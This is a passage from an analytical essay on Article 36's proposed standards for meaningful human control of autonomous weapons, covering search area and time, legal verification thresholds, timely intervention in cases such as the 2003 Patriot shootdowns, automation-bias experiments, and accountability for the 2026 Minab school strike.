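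As long as *m*, *d* and *r* are all above zero, matches always increase with area and time, so "necessarily" is justified for most battlefields. There is no increase if no civilian object can match, or if there are none in the area. A munition that responds only to the radar signals of a known air-defence system may come close to meeting the first condition, and fencing can come close to meeting the second. Article 36 pointed to the CCW's rules on certain landmines, which require a marked perimeter, military monitors and fencing or other means of keeping civilians out. It also warned that fences decay, monitors may have to flee, and such rules can shift the burden of staying away onto civilians.

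Even in an empty, fenced area, a longer search gives the commander's intentions more time to change. No count of vehicles can capture that.

The model also measures danger, whereas Article 36's second element is about knowledge. A commander who expects 11 civilian matches knows not to launch, but one who expects 0.21 cannot say whether there will be one. As the area grows, the total number of matches becomes easier to predict in relative terms, but the place and time of each strike become harder. Article 36 is right that the uncertainty about place and time matters more, because the legal judgement concerns particular attacks.

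Commanders choose *A* and *T* and can estimate the other quantities in the model. Testers can measure *m* separately for each type of vehicle, since a bus may match far more often than a small car. Recent aerial pictures give *d*, and an hour of watching the roads gives *r*. Old estimates can be badly wrong. If it is market day and there are ten vehicles per square kilometre instead of two, the expected number of matches in the small five-minute search rises from 0.21 to about one. That error raises the expected number more than letting the same search run for two hours would.

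For a weapon that fires only once, the number of real targets matters too. Article 36 noted that the chance of such a weapon hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose that one tank is there, that it always matches the target profile, and that the weapon is equally likely to strike any vehicle that matches at the start. The weapon hits the tank about 91% of the time in the 1 km² area and about 20% of the time in the 25 km² area. If the commander is only half sure that the tank is in the small area, about 77% of strikes there would hit it. A commander therefore also needs evidence that the target exists, which is why critics worry about treating "any tank in this valley" as a specific objective.

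### A weapon that reports back

The hardest case for Article 36's claim is a weapon that keeps sending information to its crew, such as an armed drone that circles the 25 km² area for two hours and transmits pictures. After an hour the crew know the traffic much better than they did at launch, so more time appears to have given them more control.

In 2019, Article 36 distinguished the time for which a machine operates from the time in which it may strike on its own sensor data, and this gives part of an answer. If the drone watches for 115 minutes and may then strike unaided within one square kilometre for five minutes, *A* is 1 and *T* is 5. The 115 minutes of watching only improve the estimate of *d*. On this reading, the drone is not a counterexample, and armies have a good reason to watch for a long time before they let a weapon strike alone.

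A drone that may strike throughout the two hours while reporting what it sees is a harder case. Its reports help if the crew stop it whenever it is about to strike a civilian vehicle. To bring 11 expected matches down to 0.21, they would have to catch about 98% of them, and a larger area gives them more to watch. A large crew with good pictures might manage it, so "necessarily" is too strong for a weapon under close supervision. But when Article 36 linked area and time to lost predictability, it was writing about "independent operation", and a weapon whose crew check each match is not very independent. The claim therefore holds for the weapons Article 36 had in mind, partly because of how it described them.

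Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can properly weigh civilian harm against military advantage before the weapon has found its actual target. He sees three ways to meet the duty to weigh them. The weapon can share sensor data with people who make the judgement, which will almost certainly slow the attack. Its software can make the judgement, which he thinks current AI cannot do well enough. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness.

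In 2017, Article 36 asked what the system can report to a commander and whether that is enough to judge if the system should continue. These questions fit the option of sharing data. Whether anyone can act on the report in time is a separate problem.

### "Everything feasible"

Under article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must do "everything feasible" to check that a target is a military objective. According to Sari, one version in the ICRC's 1973 draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that it was. The states negotiating the treaty rejected that duty as unrealistic. Several states later defined feasible as practicable or practically possible, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is,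 and how much risk their forces would run to get more.

If the army could have checked one square kilometre and the commander chose 25 for convenience, the size of the area is a poor excuse for not checking all of it. Otherwise, a duty of effort seems to become easier to meet as the area grows, because nobody can be expected to survey a whole province. Article 57 supports treating the choice of area as part of the commander's duty, because it also requires attackers to choose methods that spare civilians, though it does not mention the size of a search area.

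The law also has to settle how sure a commander must be after making the effort. Sari collects the standards in national manuals and in the ICRC's commentary on the protocol:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
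| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

Only Norway's standard converts easily into a number, which is anything above 50%. On the assumed figures, a single-shot weapon would meet that standard in the small area, even if the commander was only half sure that the tank was there, but would fail it in the large one. France and Spain might or might not accept 91% as reasonable certainty, since neither country's standard includes a percentage. Under the ICRC commentary, all these commanders would have to look for more information.

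The manuals concern a particular person or object that somebody already has in view, so this comparison stretches them beyond their purpose. Norway presumably did not mean to approve a weapon that strikes a civilian vehicle four times in ten. On Sari's view, the duty to verify also applies to the particular object that the sensor has detected, so a favourable average at launch can show only whether launching was reasonable and cannot complete the verification.

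Courts have required evidence without saying how much. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that there were military targets within the walls and found none. They did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been there as a defence. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. That ruling suggests that a commander cannot simply label a whole search area "military" and attack whatever matches a target profile inside it. Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information before an attack on a civilian accused of taking part in hostilities, and said the army bore a heavy burden of proof.

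Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty a commander needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm an error would cause. That seems right for a universal figure, but it is a weaker argument against having any figures, because states could set a lower permitted risk for weapons with large warheads or for places where more civilians live.

Armed forces already set some standards of this kind for their data. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has commanders specify in advance how accurate and recent data from detection systems must be before forces act on it, including the permitted error in a target's location. These standards do not limit how many civilian vehicles may match a profile, but they show that it is practical to set such a limit before anyone has seen a target.

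### Knowing what else might match

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) comes nearest to setting a minimum for what a commander must know. The ICRC treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike, whatever triggers it, would be lawful throughout the weapon's area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

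The ICRC concludes from this that it would be an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and which ones. It says the same of activating the weapon against enemy vehicles if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

A reviewer could check the rule that a commander must know which objects might match the target profile, by finding out whether the army has a list of those objects and has given it to the commander. If no such list exists for a sensor-fused shell, using the shell is unlawful on this reading, even if it hits a tank. But the reviewer would still have to decide whether the testers had tried enough kinds of vehicle, and the list may never be complete for a learned profile.

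The rule about expecting civilian matches is clear only at the extremes. It forbids the model's two-hour search of 25 km², where 11 matches are expected. In the small area, the chance of at least one match is 19%, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a match is then "reasonably expected". The rule is the ICRC's interpretation of the law, and states have not adopted it as a common test. Sari disagrees with part of it, arguing that the duty to verify continues after activation.

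The ICRC's proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature would also reduce what commanders need to know. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The model above would not count this error, because the bus is a lawful target at launch and so is not one of the civilian vehicles. The restriction would remove most such cases, but the chair had deleted it from the UN draft by August 2026, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

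None of these sources sets a maximum for expected civilian matches, or for the area and time that a given target profile allows. The UN text recommends limits on area and duration but gives no figures. UNIDIR's field manual (2026) takes the same approach as Article 36's 2017 paper. It sets out realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, with questions about compliance with IHL for each.

In 2019, Article 36 considered numerical limits on the number and scale of the strikes in one attack. It thought such figures were "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and preferred to emphasise general principles while the technology was still so varied. A limit of, say, 0.1 expected civilian matches would be arbitrary, since the law gives no reason to prefer it to 0.05 or 0.2. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but drivers and police can still tell when someone has broken one. Without a figure,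 two reviewers could agree on every quantity in the model and still disagree about whether the commander knew enough to launch.

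## When is human judgement or intervention timely?

The third of Article 36's key elements is "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention". Timing matters because a commander's knowledge of a target area can become outdated within hours. Before activation, a person must judge the attack using information that is still accurate, and then choose to switch the weapon on. After activation, someone may need to be able to stop the weapon or change what it is doing.

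In 2016 Article 36 justified both demands on the grounds that information becomes less accurate and relevant over time. It also expected any inquiry into a bad outcome to start from the moment of activation, even if the fault turned out to lie in the technology or the intelligence.

The NGO's 2017 questions for weapon reviewers cover only what happens after activation. Article 36 asked reviewers to consider:

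- how long the system may operate, and whether it can apply force more than once;
- what it can report back to a commander, and whether that is enough, together with other information, for an informed judgement about letting it continue;
- whether the commander can deactivate it or change its operational parameters.

This gap exists because reviewers examine a weapon before any commander has decided to use it, and so have no decision to inspect. But they could ask whether the operating procedures require a recent look at the target area, a question the 2017 paper doesn't include.

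### What a clock can measure

In 2014 Article 36 named two intervals that affect a commander's judgement: the time between choosing the target area and the attack, and the time the weapon spends searching. Their effects add up. Suppose, as in the earlier land example, that one new civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every 50 minutes. A five-minute search based on an hour-old picture ends with about 1.3 vehicles per square kilometre that the commander has never seen, and so does an hour-long search based on a five-minute-old picture. A rule that limited only the search time would allow the first search and might forbid the second.

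Someone can stop a strike only if the report reaches them, they look at it, and their order reaches the weapon, all before it fires. For example, a munition might report each match 20 seconds before striking. If the report takes three seconds to arrive, the operator needs ten seconds to look at it, and the abort order takes two seconds to act, the operator can stop the strike with five seconds to spare. If three munitions report at once, the same operator can stop only the first, because the second abort would take effect after 25 seconds. Whether intervention is possible therefore depends on both the weapon and the number of weapons per operator.

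| Interval | Measurable | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From the last look at the target area to launch | The age of the information | Whether anyone noticed what mattered in it |
| From alert to decision | The seconds taken | Whether the person considered that the machine might be wrong |
| From abort order to effect | The delay, timed on a test range | Whether anyone would give the order |

An instrument can log all three intervals, but none of them shows whether the person used the time to judge.

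### One minute in a Patriot battery

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, explains how it works in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, so Patriot had a "potential for timely intervention".

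The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

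The crew had a minute, which is enough time to think, but their training and equipment gave them little help in using it. The army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" within their rules, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

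Commanders then tried to add a second check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but having units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed the F-18.

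The director's order would have met Article 36's 2013 demand for a "positive action" by a human. The director gave it deliberately and in time, but did not know, or did not remember, what it would do.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley, an experienced specialist, called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. An assessable element would have prevented this disagreement about whether a person should have intervened.

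Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 engagements, too few to estimate an error rate. The general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four supporting cases. Another is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the navigation software. If Ding is right, a rule about how many seconds operators must have would address the wrong people. The British inquiry gives this view some support. It listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria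 for recognising missiles and a faulty transponder on the Tornado, and none was a mistake the crew made during the minute.

### Watching until impact

Commanders can require supervision of a weapon even if its designers did not, as happened with the British missile Brimstone. Its makers built it to be "fire-and-forget", but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to watch until impact, and its users then got additional means of oversight. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which Article 36 quotes, judged the missile's ability to select its own targets "ill-suited to contemporary operations".

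*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Brimstone is a partial exception, since its users improved their oversight after the missile had entered service. But they needed new equipment as well as the rule that someone must watch, because such a rule does not by itself give that person any way to redirect the missile.

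Rules of engagement are also easier to change than hardware. A peacetime weapons reviewer can check whether a missile has a data link, but cannot know whether commanders in the next war will require anyone to use it. If only the rules of engagement require supervision, a review of the weapon therefore cannot guarantee it.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. They may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert. Article 36 assumes that something like this happens when a person presses a button in response to a computer's indication, and experiments have begun to measure how often it does.

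In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst and was either right or wrong, both chosen at random.

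When the advice came from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure reliance rather than bias. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. Because the harder rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, the study cannot show how much the extra three seconds helped.

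Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

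The cadets did better, though their result is based on only 20 cases of following wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but say they cannot prove it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. That should be about half of the trials with AI advice, since the AI was right or wrong at random. But they counted 516 trials, which is nearly all of the roughly 519 with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in 44% of rounds). The 45% therefore seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

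Both experiments probably underestimate how much a weapon crew would defer to a good system, because the advice was wrong half the time and a good system would rarely be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving Article 36's first element, reliable technology, can therefore weaken the third. Training may not remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

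The experiments also could not measure the mistake that matters most for intervention, which is people failing to act because the machine has not prompted them to. In the rounds without a recommendation, participants could not change their first answer. Someone supervising a weapon that is already searching mainly risks this kind of error.

People can also err by overruling the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding treats the same case as evidence of flawed software development. Letting a person make the final decision on an attack helps only if that person is more likely to correct errors than to introduce them.

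Armies could test their own crews in the same way, by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many of the attacks on them the crew stops. They would also have to count the attacks on genuine targets that the crew stops by mistake, because a crew that stopped every attack would catch every error. If a crew catches all of 30 planted errors, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. A crew that missed 8.3% of errors, as the cadets did, would catch all 30 only about 7% of the time. The exercise would need 3,000 alerts to keep the errors realistically rare, at say one in every 100 alerts.

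### Old data and a false report

Two cases from the 2026 war with Iran test what "timely judgement" requires, though neither involved an autonomous weapon. Both involved decision support, which is software that informs people who then decide.

On the first day of the war, American forces struck 1,000 targets. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, though questions about Maven's role remain open. If that explanation is right, the first demand was not met, because people made their decision using information that was no longer true. A limit on the age of target data might have caught the error.

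The other case would have passed such a limit. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, reported that American forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

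The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident.

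Intervention only just worked in this case, because boarding a ship takes long enough for someone to check. Judgement had failed earlier, although there was time for it. The familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence, so its readers had no particular reason to doubt it. Article 36's condition that people should know *why* an object has been suggested as a target, which it dropped after 2013, would have applied directly.

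Reports of how long people take to review targets can be wrong. Keating repeats the Israeli magazine *+972*'s account of Israeli personnel acting as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that proposed targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably incorrect, and that targeting errors reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important judgement came before any operator looked at a name, and measuring how long operators took would not have captured it.

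### Defences that are faster than people

Armed forces object that requiring human intervention would disable their missile defences. Hawley, who is sceptical of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to take part directly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the usual compromise, in which the system runs automatically and a person can override it.

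The objection is sound for ballistic missiles, but Patriot's history shows how easily armies extend it to other targets. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, and the army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the army came to rely on it despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley urged caution in 1992 but "got nowhere".

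Speed was a poor reason for shooting down the Tornado, since a slower response would probably have saved it. The F-18 is a harder case, because the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile, the type of target for which speed matters most. When people have no time to correct such an error, they can only exercise effective control through decisions they make beforehand.

People can decide a great deal beforehand. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have, instead of the many types available worldwide. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. The planners who wrote the return routes for coalition aircraft had not taken account of where the batteries stood. People could have corrected all of this days before the crew had only a minute to decide whether to fire.

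A decision made in advance can therefore satisfy the first demand if it meets three conditions that follow from Article 36's reasoning. The person who makes it must know the particular place and period. The facts behind it must not change unnoticed before the weapon fires. The decision must cover only one attack, because Article 36 holds that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

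A ship's crew meets all three conditions if it switches on its missile defence when an attack is approaching, over a stretch of sea it has been watching. A battery left in automatic mode for a week beneath a busy air route meets them only if someone renews the decision as the traffic changes. The time between renewals depends on how fast the facts can change, and may be minutes near an airfield and hours over empty sea. A ministry that writes the decision into software years earlier fails the first condition, even if the software is good.

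### Can a reviewer assess the two demands?

Judgement before activation cannot be assessed at present. An investigator can establish who decided, when, and how old the information was, and an exercise with planted errors could show whether a crew notices them. But Article 36 set no maximum age for information and no pass mark for such an exercise, and neither does the UN text. Reviewers of a single past attack would still argue about what the person had considered, even with a complete log, as they did over the F-18.

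Intervention after activation is easier to test, because engineers can check whether people can recall a weapon, time the abort and compare it with the warning the weapon gives. States would still have to decide which weapons need this capacity. Article 36 wrote only that longer-running systems "may" need it, and the UN text accepts self-destruction instead. A workable rule would require enough warning for a trained operator to receive it, look and stop the strike while handling as many weapons in the air as the army intends to assign them. Patriot might have met such a rule in 2003, since its operators could abort a missile in flight. Exercises with planted errors would still be needed to show whether crews who can intervene actually do.

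## What would show that someone is accountable?

Planted errors in an exercise can show how well a crew catches mistakes. Under Article 36's last element, somebody must also explain the decision when a real attack kills the wrong people, and face the consequences if the decision was bad. By 2016 Article 36 had extended this element from the people who carry out an attack to the organisations behind the weapon, but had not specified the "certain standard" they had to meet.

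In its 2016 paper, Article 36 also insisted on accountability for actions "at the most local level", so those organisations were to answer alongside the commander, not in their place. If only the agency that drew a bad map had to answer for a strike, a commander who never looked at the map would not be held accountable.

In 2017 Article 36 said that weapon reviewers should ensure that a system and its operating procedures "allow for command responsibility". It said they should also consider which policies, procedures and administrative structures would make someone besides the commander accountable for the technical performance of the system and its components.

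The first task is hard to fail if read loosely, because every army has commanders. The second is more demanding, because a wrong strike might result from a fault in the seeker, the target library or a recent software update, and different firms may have supplied each. But the paper uses "ensure" for the first task and only "consider" for the second, so a reviewer who considered the structures and found none would still have done what Article 36 asked.

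### Command responsibility

In law, command responsibility concerns crimes that subordinates commit. Soldiers often use the term more broadly, to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent breaches of the law and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen.

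Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, similarly makes military commanders liable if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes. The "should have known" test arguably reaches further than article 86, because it can cover a commander who had no warning only because he never asked for reports.

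Under either treaty, a prosecutor has to show that a subordinate committed a crime, that the superior knew or should have known about it, and that the superior failed to act. An autonomous weapon makes each of these harder to prove.

### The argument that nobody would answer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), six years before Article 36 published its first list, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He thought that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could do so when a machine really chooses its own targets. The programmer cannot foresee what a learning system will do, the commander does not control the machine's choices, and nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to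 control them but are not responsible enough to take the blame.

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic reached a similar result. They accepted that a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime could go to prison. In other cases they thought command responsibility would fail, because a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit the crime that a superior is supposed to prevent. Even without that obstacle, a commander often could not predict the particular unlawful act and could not always prevent it, for example if communications had failed or the weapon acted too fast.

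Human Rights Watch did not expect civil courts to fill the accountability gap. American law protects the military from lawsuits over its policy choices, its combat activities in wartime and its acts in foreign countries. It also protects manufacturers that followed government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Even without these immunities, victims would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective, since civilian deaths do not by themselves show a defect. Human Rights Watch also considered a scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault, but rejected it as a substitute for accountability because it would punish and deter nobody.

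### The replies

One reply is that command responsibility is the wrong doctrine to apply. Human Rights Watch treated the weapon as roughly analogous to a soldier, while Article 36 has always treated it as a machine. With an artillery shell, the question is whether the person who fired it committed a crime. On this view, whoever activates an autonomous weapon is likewise directly responsible for the attack, as Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2015 and Kwik in 2022. The ICRC's reading of the law supports them, since it treats activating a weapon without knowing which objects might trigger it as an indiscriminate attack.

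This refutes much of the argument. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has accepted that risk, so "I could not have foreseen it" is a poor defence.

The reply works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose testers have shown that a munition strikes a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 flights, the ministry has accepted that rate, and commanders launch 10,000 of them in suitable places. They should expect about ten wrong strikes, and there may be no individual who has done anything a court would punish. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents of this kind, as when a bomb's fins jam, but here someone chose the rate, and that person should have to defend it. Article 36's second question for reviewers matters most in this situation, because command responsibility does not cover the official who approved the test results.

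Another reply is that the state remains responsible whatever the machine does. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum discussed a harder case, in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States did not have enough control over the contra rebels in Nicaragua to answer for their crimes, although it had funded and trained them. That test concerns groups outside a state's own forces, so a state cannot use it to avoid responsibility for autonomous weapons that its own soldiers launch.

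State responsibility is a good answer to the claim that *nobody* would be responsible, but it does little to satisfy the demand for punishment. It also depends on another government or a court being able to pursue a case against the state.

The 2016 memorandum also proposed a remedy for the accountability gap. If the law required meaningful human control, a commander could face prosecution for using any weapon without it, whether or not the weapon had caused unlawful harm. Drink-driving is likewise an offence even if the driver hits no one. But drivers can be expected to obey that law because it sets a limit, whereas states have not agreed how much control is "sufficient". Until they do, a court could hardly convict a commander for having too little. The remedy therefore depends on making the other three elements more exact.

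### What could a reviewer look for?

Article 36 did not specify which records a state should keep, but its two questions suggest some. The table distinguishes between arrangements that a reviewer can inspect before anyone uses a weapon and events that can happen only after an attack.

| Evidence | When | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures that name who authorises each attack | Before | Whether that person understood the attack |
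| Logs of target data, warnings, orders and software versions | Before | Who may read them after a bad strike |
| An investigation procedure with an investigator outside the chain of command | Before | Whether anyone will follow it |
| Contracts that give investigators access to the supplier's software and data | Before | Whether the supplier kept the version in use |
| An inquiry | After | How far it looked |
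| Published findings | After | Whether anyone acted on them |
| A sanction, a correction or compensation | After | Whether it reached the right people |

Reviewers could check most of the evidence from before an attack with yes-or-no questions, and they could test the logs. They could pick one engagement from an exercise, give the records to an investigator who had not been there, and ask who approved the target, on what information, and which software the weapon was running. If the investigator could not tell, the weapon would fail the test. This test would be easier than measuring whether a crew exercises judgement.

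Some existing rules partly address the need for records. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy provides for reviews and training certificates, and in 2020 the Pentagon also adopted a principle that its AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. However, the principle does not list the records to keep. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic logs in high-risk civilian systems but excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The UN text's nearest equivalent to a duty to keep records was probably the word "traceable", which negotiators cut in September 2026.

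An army could have every item in the upper half of the table, but without published records or audits, outsiders would have to take its word for it. In 2013 Article 36 noted that the British government kept both its rules of engagement and its weapon reviews confidential. When asked, ministers also declined to commit to telling Parliament before they deployed an autonomous weapon.

### The school in Minab

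The strike on the primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how much outsiders can learn when records stay secret. American forces were using Palantir's Maven software, which recommended targets, and people decided what to attack. It should therefore be easier to hold someone accountable than in the cases Sparrow had in mind.

Two cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more, but a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

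Officials knew fairly quickly who had fired. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published on 11 March, describes a preliminary finding that also pointed to the United States. President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "mistakes are made". In July, more than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

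It is less certain why the missiles hit a school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then recommended it as a target, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. CNN's sources, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), put more blame on people. They said the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency".

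These accounts come from anonymous officials, and they could all be true. Each points to different people who might be accountable: whoever failed to update the records, the officers who passed over the warnings, or the officials who cut the specialists. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iran's navy, a priority of this war, had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain the old data. It also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. According to the newspaper, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

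Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The reported finding is that reliance on the software was one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and reduced staffing, so the headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which agrees with Bloomberg's account of how Maven was used.

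The case also exposes a weakness in Article 36's question about technical performance. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed. If the records listed the site as "Revolutionary Guards", software that recommended it worked as designed, and a review of its performance might clear it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. If he is right, the people who wrote the requirements should also be accountable, but the 2017 question does not clearly cover them.

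### A mistake or a crime?

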